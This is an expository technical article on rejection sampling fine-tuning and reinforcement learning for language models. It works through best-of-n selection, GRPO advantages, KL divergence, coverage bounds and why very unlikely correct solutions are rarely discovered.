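# What rejection sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can discover beyond the current policy

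## Two ways of learning from a model's own samples

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) both train a language model on text it has produced. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and a training step adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers apply both methods after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text from very large collections of writing. They often use them on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. Neither method needs a person to write out a correct solution, but a model that learns only from its own responses might only learn to repeat its better ones more often.

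### Policies and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it uses the prompt and the tokens already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The base model is the policy at the start of a given stage of training, regardless of any earlier training.

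Rewards come from either a verifier or a learned reward model. A verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or runs submitted code against tests. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier that returns 1 or 0, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making this approach popular. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements about which of two responses is better. It can score any response, including advice or an essay that no program could check, but it makes mistakes. The reward model trained in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reached 75.5% accuracy on validation data.

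### Eight answers to one prompt

Suppose a model answers the prompt "What is the sum of the positive divisors of 36?" eight times. Two responses give the correct answer, 91, and six are wrong.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Weight in RFT | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the nine divisors and adds them | 91 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Factors 36 and multiplies 7 by 13 | 91 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
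| Leaves out 36 itself (three responses) | 55 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Counts 6 twice (two responses) | 97 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Lists the nine divisors, then adds wrongly | 81 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

RFT keeps the two responses that end in 91 and discards the six wrong ones. The developer then trains the model on the two as if a teacher had supplied them as worked examples. At each position, training raises the probability of the token in the kept response. The result would be the same if there had been sixty wrong responses instead of six.

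Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew 100 responses per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept one correct response for each distinct list of equations. This rule would keep both solutions to the divisor problem but drop a third that did the same additions in different words. Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-7B, produced an average of 53.3 correct responses per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. Adding the distinct responses to the human-written solutions in its training data raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version produced more correct responses (88.7 per question) but fewer distinct ones (2.78), and adding them did not help: its accuracy was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. These results come from one benchmark,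 and the larger model had overfitted the training questions, but they suggest that variety among the correct responses matters more than their number.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that uses all eight responses. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. The advantages in the group sum to zero. A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. It would get +2.65 if it were the only correct one among eight, and +7.94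 if it were the only one among 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*.

The original GRPO experiments scored responses with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version used in the arithmetic above, where a verifier scores each response 0 or 1. In both versions, clipping limits how much an update gains from moving a token's probability far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, points out that developers often draw many more samples per prompt for GRPO than for older RL methods, because an advantage is only a comparison with other responses to the same prompt.

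When all eight rewards are equal, each equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives GRPO no signal. How often this happens depends on the success probability p, the chance that one sampled response to the prompt is correct. Eight samples are all wrong about 10% of the time at p = 0.25, and 99.2% of the time at p = 0.001. RFT also gets no signal when all eight are wrong, because it has nothing to keep, but unlike GRPO it trains on all eight when they are all correct. Yao and colleagues point out that if RFT draws the same number of samples for every prompt, most of the responses it keeps come from prompts the model already finds easy.

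Finer rewards can break such ties. The rewards in the table are binary, so they only separate right from wrong. A graded reward also ranks the failures, and might give 0.5 to the response that listed all nine divisors but added them incorrectly. With a learned reward model, exact ties are rare, and a developer who keeps the top response of eight always has something to train on, even if all eight are wrong.

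An outcome reward is a single score for the finished response, so it doesn't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. For the response that ended in 81, GRPO lowers the probability of every token, including those of the correct list. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, so the list could earn 1 and the addition 0. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

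The methods also differ in when they sample. In RFT, the developer collects responses to the whole set of prompts from one fixed policy, then trains on the selected ones for many steps. In RL, the sampling policy keeps changing. *DeepSeekMath* updated the model once after each round of sampling, so the next group of answers came from a slightly different model. Iterated RFT lies in between. It repeats the whole RFT procedure, and each round samples from the model that the previous round produced.

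### Selecting an answer and changing the model

A developer can also use the eight samples without any training. In best-of-n selection, the system draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert stresses that this leaves the model unchanged, and he notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. If the highest-reward response to the divisor problem is correct, the user sees 91. The system needs another eight samples for the next user who asks, because p is still 0.25. A real user's question usually has no reference answer to check against, so the system has to select a response using a learned reward model or some other substitute.

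Like best-of-n selection, RFT draws and scores samples, but it then trains the model on the ones it selects. The repeated sampling happens during training, and afterwards a single response is more likely to be right. The gain can also carry over to prompts outside the training set, while best-of-n selection on one prompt cannot improve responses to others.

Two measures help in describing what such training has changed. The first is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled responses. At k = 1 it shows how dependable a single response is. At large k it shows the policy's coverage, the share of problems for which a correct response turns up at all within that many samples; where coverage is low, a success takes very many samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n responses,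 counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that k responses picked from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the final figure is the average over problems. With n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the observed 0.25 as p, gives 0.68 for k = 4, and Chen and colleagues show that it underestimates pass@k on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the n responses must be independent draws for the same prompt and that n must be reasonably large relative to k. A real measurement would need more than the eight draws used in this example.

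The other measure is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. If training raises the total probability of correct answers to the divisor problem from 0.25 to 0.5, and leaves the proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones unchanged, the divergence is 0.14 nats. Moving from 0.25 to certainty gives a divergence of 1.39 nats, and moving from one in a million to certainty gives 13.8. If the new policy can produce a response to which the old policy gave a probability of exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Dong and colleagues note that training with a KL penalty discourages responses that the initial model rarely gives and blocks any that the initial model cannot give.

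### From expert iteration to RFT

The loop of producing, selecting and imitating is older than today's language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied a version called expert iteration to the board game Hex. A slow tree search looks ahead from a position, a neural network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the loop with a language model, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They had it write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated. The loop stalled once the model solved no new problems, because failed problems supplied nothing to train on. To get training data from those problems, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, collected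 the reasoning it then wrote, and deleted the hint before training. In 2023 Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT, which scores responses with a learned reward model and trains on the best of K in each round, while Yuan and colleagues ran a single round with a correctness check and called it rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The same year, Gulcehre and colleagues proposed ReST (reinforced self-training), which used graded rewards and raised the reward threshold from one training step to the next. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST to a binary reward and went back to the base model for each round of training. The names now overlap, and Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, treat RAFT and rejection sampling fine-tuning as one algorithm.

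In expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues valued tree search because it can find strong sequences of moves far from what the network would play unaided. Singh and colleagues replaced search with plain sampling, as most work on language models does, so the only candidates are those the current policy produces. Some papers also use the name RFT when the candidates come from an outside source. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a procedure in which a stronger teacher model, such as GPT-4, writes the responses and a filter removes the wrong ones. A student trained this way can learn solutions that it would almost never have written itself, but the teacher discovered them.

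### Zero and negligible probability

In principle, a language model sampling from itself can find any solution of finite length, even a correct proof of a theorem it has never come close to proving. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a probability above zero at every position, and so does every response of finite length.

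A correct response can have a probability above zero and still be too unlikely to turn up in practice. If each of the 200 tokens in a particular solution has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The probability of sampling any correct response, p, is higher, because many wordings express the same solution and their probabilities add up. But p can be tiny as well. If it is one in a million, 100 samples have about one chance in 10,000 of containing a success, and a developer would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of seeing one. A probability is negligible when it is so far below one over the number of samples that the response will almost surely not appear.

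Sampling settings shift this boundary. Developers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A token whose score is 10 below the top token's is about 22,000 times less likely than the top token at temperature 1, and about 1.6 million times less likely at 0.7, the value Yuan and colleagues used. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a fixed total probability, and gives all others a probability of zero. The *DeepSeekMath* team used nucleus sampling and named it as a possible reason why their RL made correct answers more dependable without increasing the share of problems the model could solve in many attempts.

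What either method can discover therefore depends on the base model, the prompt and the number of samples a developer can generate. Some correct responses are probable enough to appear among those samples. If training only makes these responses more frequent, researchers call the result sharpening. To go beyond sharpening, training on the sampled responses would have to make other correct responses, whose probability was negligible at the start, likely enough to be sampled too.

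## What one round of best-of-n selection does to a policy

Best-of-n selection turns one policy into another. Because the n samples are random, each response has some probability of being returned. Simple algebra relates these probabilities to the base model's and gives a limit on what one round of selection can reach. RFT then trains a model to imitate the selected responses, but the model does so imperfectly.

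### How selection reweights responses

Assume first that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward, and that n samples almost never include the same response twice. These assumptions nearly hold for long responses scored by a learned reward model. For a given response, let F be the probability that one sample from the base model has a lower reward, so a response with F = 0.9 beats nine out of ten samples on average.

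Selection returns this response when one of the n samples is the response and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n positions can hold it, and the others all score lower with probability F^(n−1). Therefore:

new probability = base probability × n × F^(n−1)

For a given n, the multiplier n × F^(n−1) depends only on a response's rank, so doubling every reward score would not change which responses are selected. With n = 4, the median response (F = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and a response near the top becomes almost four times as likely. Increasing n concentrates probability on the highest-ranked responses. With n = 64, the multiplier is above 1 only where F exceeds 0.936, so even a response that beats 90% of the others becomes about twelve times less likely.

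One measure of the change is the win rate, the probability that a response from the new policy has a higher reward than one from the base model. If we draw n + 1 samples from the base model and set one aside, best-of-n selection picks the best of the remaining n. The selected response has a lower reward than the one set aside only if the latter is the best of all n + 1. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

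The other quantity is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the multiplier over selected responses. It equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F over those responses. For ordinary samples, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The selected response has the largest of n such values, whose logarithm averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Largest multiplier | Share of responses that become more likely | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
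|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 37% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 | 17% | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 64 | 6.4% | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.91 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound for discrete responses, which include all text. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n selection returns 1 with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n. It is too high because it assumes that another sample could always improve on the best so far, but more samples change nothing once the best possible response has been found.

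The exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response is the share of responses scoring at or below it, raised to the power n, minus the share scoring below it, raised to the power n. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as it usually would be for an essay prompt. For "What is the capital of France?", where a few responses have most of the probability, the formula already overestimated the KL at n = 20 on Google's Gemma 9B model. The win rate n/(n + 1) is an upper bound for the same reason.

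### The factor-n limit

The largest multiplier in the table is n, and no way of choosing among n samples from the base policy can make a response more than n times as likely. A response can be chosen only if it appears among the samples. Each sample has the same base probability of being that response, so the chance that it appears at least once is at most n times that probability.

The proof holds for any reward, whether perfect, random or mistaken, and allows for ties and repeated samples. It also extends to sets of responses. If the correct responses to a prompt have total probability p, best-of-n selection returns a correct one with probability at most np. With 64 samples, a success probability of one in a million rises to at most 64 in a million, even with a perfect reward model.

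*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) derives the same limit from the exact best-of-n distribution. It writes the multiplier as a penalty for low rank, which is at most 1, times a correction for repeated samples, which is between 1 and n.

### Why best-of-n is hard to beat on win rate

Developers usually want a higher reward without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, and they use KL divergence from the base model as a rough measure of the change. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate against the base model for a given divergence. A policy's win rate is the average over its responses of F, the probability that a response beats one drawn from the base model. The policy that maximises this average at a fixed divergence multiplies each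 response's base probability by e^(cF) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a larger c allows a larger divergence.

Best-of-n selection comes very close to this optimum. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the win rate is 66.7% for selection and 67.6% for the optimal policy with the same divergence. The gap narrows as n grows because the selected responses then have F close to 1, where F^(n−1) and e^(cF) rise with rank in nearly the same way.

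Sessa and colleagues also show that the best-of-n distribution is exactly the optimum of an RL problem with a KL penalty, if the reward is log F (with a small correction for repeated samples) and the penalty has weight 1/(n − 1). Drawing more samples therefore corresponds to weakening the penalty. For the raw reward instead of the rank, *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that a "soft" version of selection reaches the RL optimum as the number of samples goes to infinity. This version picks among the samples at random, with odds that rise exponentially with reward.

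These results are about efficiency and matter less for discovery. A win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, and it depends on the same reward used for selection. At n = 64, the selected response beats 98.5% of the base model's responses, but on a hard problem it can still be wrong. A small divergence also means the new policy stays close to the base model, which is a drawback when the base model almost never solves the problem.

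### Right-or-wrong rewards

A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 produces ties, so F no longer ranks the responses. If the system picks at random among the correct samples, and returns a wrong one only when all n are wrong, the probability of a correct answer rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n. The relative probabilities of the correct responses stay the same, so selection does not favour an elegant proof over a clumsy one.

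RFT with a verifier usually keeps every correct response. Each kept response is a draw from the base model conditioned on success, so the probability of every correct response is divided by p, the base model's success rate, and that of every wrong response falls to zero. Beirami and colleagues analyse the equivalent procedure of sampling until a response passes. It takes 1/p samples on average and produces a policy with a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the base model and a win rate of 1 − p/2 against it, counting ties as half a win.

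However, the conditioning applies only to prompts for which at least one sampled response was correct. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and n = 64, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. When it happens, the kept responses come from a distribution in which every correct response is 100 times as likely as in the base model. In the other 53% of cases the prompt contributes nothing, so the average increase is about 0.47 × 100, or 47 times, which is within the limit of 64. Among 1,000 prompts of this difficulty, about 474 would contribute to the training set. At p = 0.0001, only about six would.

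"Success" in this calculation means passing the verifier. A response can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and conditioning on success makes such responses more likely too. Singh and colleagues saw many more of these responses in preliminary experiments where they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, a technique used in STaR.

### Choosing what to train on

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the details of RFT, including which prompts to use and how to choose the reward model, are poorly documented in the literature.

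With a learned reward model, the natural rule is to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt. This can help much more than filtering by a minimum score. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compared the two for a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting the next item a user will choose. The reward was how much the reasoning raised the probability of the correct item. Almost every prompt had at least one response with a positive score, so dropping the prompts that had none removed only 2.4% to 3.2% of the training examples and improved the model little. Keeping the best of five responses produced most of the gain, because the scores for the same user varied widely.

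With a verifier, the simplest rule is to keep every correct response, but this can strongly favor easy prompts. If each of n responses to a prompt is correct with probability p, the expected number of correct responses is np. At n = 64, a prompt with p = 0.9 supplies about 58 examples on average and a prompt with p = 0.01 supplies 0.64, a ratio of 90 to 1.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in MetaMathQA, a public dataset of filtered responses from GPT-3.5. In the part of MetaMathQA that resamples answers to competition problems from the MATH training set, 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of five difficulty levels had no correct response. That level made up only 10.5% of the examples, although it is the largest level in the original training set.

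Capping the number of responses kept per prompt reduces the imbalance, but only by removing examples from easy prompts. A cap of four lowers the ratio from 90:1 to about 6:1. STaR effectively had a cap of one, since it generated a single solution per problem.

To add hard examples, a developer has to draw more samples on hard problems. Tong and colleagues tried two rules for this. One kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct responses, and the other set a target that rose with difficulty, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Both capped the number of attempts. Models trained on either dataset had higher average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the same number of examples (about 590,000) collected by sampling every problem equally. The responses came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which had already been through RL, and most of the models trained on them were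 not that model. The experiment supports balancing the training set, but it does not measure what a model can find by sampling from itself.

*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses less compute by drawing two samples for every problem, ten more for those still unsolved, and 100 for those that remain. *Aryabhata* (2025), which presents a model for Indian engineering entrance exams, drew only four samples per question. It excluded the 31,470 questions without a correct response from fine-tuning and used them only in RL.

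Yuan and colleagues removed duplicate solutions, which balances the solutions to a single prompt because a method that turned up once then counts as much as the usual one. Accuracy was similar when they kept the duplicates, but removing them gave better results on three of four models and took much less training time.

Doubling LLaMA-7B's samples from 50 to 100 raised the average number of distinct correct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling samples from several models raised the average to about 13, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 41.7% from its own samples. Some of the extra solutions came from other models, so the factor-n limit on LLaMA-7B's own samples does not apply to them. For samples from a single model, the limit still holds after duplicate removal and caps, because these rules can only keep solutions that appear among the n samples.

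### Where the trained model departs from the ideal

The training step uses the ordinary supervised loss, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to each token in the kept responses. Singh and colleagues write this as a reward-weighted loss in which wrong responses have zero weight. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the loss would be lowest when the model exactly reproduced the distribution of the kept responses.

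A real training set has only one or a few responses per prompt. Several passes over them can make a kept response nearly certain, even if the base model gave it a probability of one in a million. Training then multiplies that response's probability by far more than 64. The limit of 64 still holds on average over possible draws, because sampling would produce such a response for no more than about 64 of every million such prompts.

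The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on solutions to one problem changes the probabilities of responses to others, including problems for which sampling produced no correct response. The factor-n limit does not bound this generalisation. It is the main way one round of RFT could achieve more than selection alone, and we can only find out how much by experiment.

The opposite failure is that the model learns too little. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the best of eight responses to each prompt, and it improved only marginally. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards seven of every eight samples. Those samples contain information. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that on some mathematics problems a model repeatedly produces the same wrong solution, which suggests a specific misconception,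 while on others its rare failures come from unstable intermediate steps. A loss computed only on correct responses cannot use this difference.

### Closer imitations

Gui and colleagues propose BoNBoN, a method that trains on both the best and the worst of the n responses. Its loss combines a supervised loss on the best response with a term that compares the two responses, much as direct preference optimization (DPO) does with pairs of a better and a worse response. This term measures how much training has changed the logarithm of the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's, and pushes that change towards a target value. The best-of-n formula gives the target as (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18.1 for n = 8, so the developer does not have to tune the strength of the comparison.

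Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. The comparison alone can reach its target by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst response's probability falls further. In the experiments, this moved probability towards very long responses. The supervised part keeps the best response likely. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, BoNBoN came closer to the best-of-n trade-off than DPO or supervised training. DPO settings with similar win rates nearly doubled the average response length. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments show how well each method imitates selection, but not whether people would prefer the responses.

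*BOND* addresses a different weakness of the supervised loss, which penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to anything selection might return, but only weakly for producing responses that selection would almost never return. The policy can therefore spread its probability too widely. *BOND* adds a second term, computed on the model's own responses, that penalises those which selection would rarely return. The gradient of this term is a policy gradient with log F as the reward, so the method combines supervised fine-tuning with RL. In a summarisation test that used 16 samples per prompt to estimate F, weighting the two terms equally brought the model close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures. The supervised term alone gave lower-ranked responses.

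The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt: one from the current model and two from an anchor, a slowly updated average of the model's recent parameters. The model's response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals log F at F = 0.5. Because the anchor moves, the target becomes the best of two samples from an already improved policy, and the effects of successive selections compound. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for the same KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method did at any of four penalty strengths.

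### Fine-tuning or selection at answering time

Both methods exist to avoid drawing n samples for every user. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically whether fine-tuning also gives better answers than selection, for models that generate strings of bits. In this setting, the fine-tuned model learns from responses that are always correct. Selection leaves the base model unchanged and uses a reward model, trained on samples labelled right or wrong, to pick the best of n samples. The fine-tuning data are therefore more like worked examples from a perfect teacher than like RFT data, where correct responses have to be found by sampling.

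Fine-tuning has the advantage over best-of-n selection when the model can represent the correct rule for choosing the next token and the training responses follow that rule exactly. Its error bound then grows only with the logarithm of the response length. When the reward checks only the final token, the number of training examples needed for selection can grow in proportion to the length, because the reward model is trained only on whether that token was right, while the fine-tuned model is trained on every token.

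The result can reverse when these conditions fail. If the model cannot represent the correct rule, fine-tuning may end with a reward of zero, even though some other setting of its parameters would earn full reward. During training the model continues from a correct beginning, but when answering it continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake can lead it into situations it never saw in training. Selection avoids this problem because it chooses among whole responses from the base model. Selection can also learn from fewer examples when the training responses are correct but vary at random. Kept responses in RFT vary in this way, so this case may be closer to practice than the one that favours fine-tuning. These are worst-case constructions, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

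Somerstep and colleagues connect their theory to a 2021 experiment on GSM8K by Cobbe and colleagues, in which selecting answers with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. They suggest the models in that experiment could not fit the training data perfectly, and recommend fine-tuning as models become more expressive and tasks require longer responses.

Their guarantees for selection also require the base model to succeed on every prompt with at least some fixed probability p. The theory prescribes roughly ln(n)/p samples per answer, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 training examples, that is about 900 samples per answer if p is one in a hundred, and about nine million if p is one in a million.

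## Why very unlikely solutions are missed

The number of samples that best-of-n selection needs grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that each sample is correct. Sampling until a correct answer appears takes 1/p samples on average. Every search takes at least one sample, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again, so its average length E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For small p, a set of 1/p samples includes a correct one about 63% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 3/p samples.

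### Coverage over a set of prompts

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, put a number on a policy's coverage by averaging 1/p over the prompts. The number, written C here, is a cost, so a low C means good coverage. Consider a set with three kinds of prompt:

| Share of prompts | p | Average samples per success (1/p) | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
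| 90% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9% | 0.01 | 100 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |

Here C is 110.8, and the hardest 1% of prompts account for 90% of it.

C also limits how often best-of-n selection fails: if the reward always ranks correct responses above wrong ones, the probability of failure is at most C/n. For a single prompt, finding a correct response takes 1/p samples on average. The probability that it takes more than n samples is at most 1/(pn), because otherwise the long searches alone would push the average above 1/p. Averaging this bound over the prompts gives C/n.

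The bound C/n holds for any mixture of prompts, but it can be loose. With 64 samples per prompt, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, while the actual failure rate is 5.7%. With 11,080 samples per prompt, the bound is 1% and the actual rate is 0.33%.

Because a few extreme prompts can dominate an average, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) uses a measure of coverage tied to a particular number of samples, n. It takes a reference policy that gives good responses and computes how often one of those responses is at least n times less likely under the model than under the reference. If the reference gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1/p, and the measure for the prompts in the table is 10% at n = 64 and 1% at n = 1,000. The paper proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n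 selection to succeed. The usual pretraining objective can be a poor guide to coverage. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from its training distribution kept falling during pretraining, while its coverage sometimes got worse.

### Ten decisions in a row

A solution can be extremely unlikely even when no single step is very unlikely. Suppose a proof requires ten decisions, such as which lemma to apply or which quantity to substitute, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier ones were correct. The probability of the whole proof is the product, 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. The chance that 64 samples contain it is about 6 in a billion. A developer who drew 64 samples every second would wait about five years on average for the first success.

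Now suppose a checker can judge each decision as soon as the model has made it, and the model can try again from that point. Each correct decision takes ten tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 100. Less frequent checks also help:

| Number of checks | Decisions before each check | Chance of passing each check | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at the end) | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
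| 2 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

When only the final result is checked, the expected number of tries is the product of the tries needed for each of the ten decisions, whereas checking after every decision reduces it to their sum. Compared with checking only at the end, even one extra check at the halfway point reduces the number of tries by a factor of 50,000.

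The probability of a solution depends much more on the number of points at which the model usually goes wrong than on the number of tokens. Most tokens in a proof are nearly certain once the writer has chosen the approach, so they hardly reduce the proof's probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on graph-reasoning problems of different lengths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but coverage did not depend on length.

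### The same limit in reinforcement learning

With a binary outcome reward, RFT and GRPO get no signal from a prompt when every sample is wrong. The same is true of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. REINFORCE multiplies each sampled response's reward by the direction in parameter space that would make that response more likely, then averages the results. Huang and colleagues point out that with rewards of 1 and 0, this average is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. Giving wrong responses a reward of −1 instead would change the policy after a failed batch, but only by steering it away from the responses already tried, and almost all of the untried responses are wrong too.

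If an RL run visited the ten-decision prompt a million times and drew 64 samples each time, the chance of at least one success would be 0.6%, as long as p stayed the same. In practice p changes, because RL keeps updating the policy it samples from. The current policy's coverage therefore determines how much RL can learn, and Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can collapse even while the average reward rises.

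### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) works out the consequences for a simplified language model. The model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each one from k options. It scores each option with a weighted sum of features that describe the prompt, the tokens so far and the option itself, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Training changes only the weights and leaves the features fixed, like training only the last layer of a neural network.

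Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The model must also be capable of solving the task, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token higher than every alternative by a margin of at least γ whenever the tokens before it are correct.

This model is trained with a plain policy gradient, which leaves the weights unchanged after a wrong response and takes an ordinary supervised step on a correct one. With this reward, the method amounts to RFT with an update after every correct response, so the analysis is informative about both.

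The first result covers prompts that the base model already has a reasonable chance of answering correctly. If it gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the number of training steps needed to reduce the expected error on these prompts to ε is proportional to 1/(αγ²ε), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor 1/α appears because a response with probability α takes 1/α attempts to sample, on average. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu say that a prompt is within the base model's support if α shrinks no faster than a power of the response length N, in which case training is efficient.

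To describe the error over all prompts, they define the likelihood quantile. Sort the prompts by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, from lowest to highest. The likelihood quantile at ε is the probability found a fraction ε of the way along. For the three kinds of prompt in the first table, it is 0.01 at ε = 5% and 0.0001 at ε = 0.5%. A developer who can accept a 5% error rate can give up on the hardest prompts, so the quantile at 5% sets the cost. In their best algorithm, which draws more samples after a failure, the number of responses to score grows as

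(1/quantile at ε + 1/ε) / γ²

Lowering the target error from 5% to 0.5% therefore raises the first term from 100 to 10,000.

The barrier appears when the base model does little better than random guessing on more than a fraction ε of the prompts. The quantile is then close to k^(−N), the probability of guessing all N tokens correctly at random when each has k options, and the number of responses to score grows exponentially with N. With 32 options and 128 tokens, k^N is about 10^193.

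Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct cases in which every learner with access to the base model and an outcome reward needs about as many scored responses as their own algorithm. They also prove that better pretraining cannot always help. In the worst case, any pretraining method with fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples leaves the quantile at ε no higher than random guessing would. With many more examples, pretraining alone reaches an error of ε. In these cases, RL with outcome rewards either needs exponentially many scored responses or has little left to improve.

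A synthetic experiment with these values of k and N used prompts from 32 clusters. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below one in a trillion at the centres of four clusters. Over 4,000 RL steps with 1,024 samples each, training on outcome rewards left the probability near zero for all four, while clusters that started with a higher probability improved. The design made it hard for learning to spread between clusters, because each lay along its own coordinate direction and the prompt features learned in one were of little use in another.

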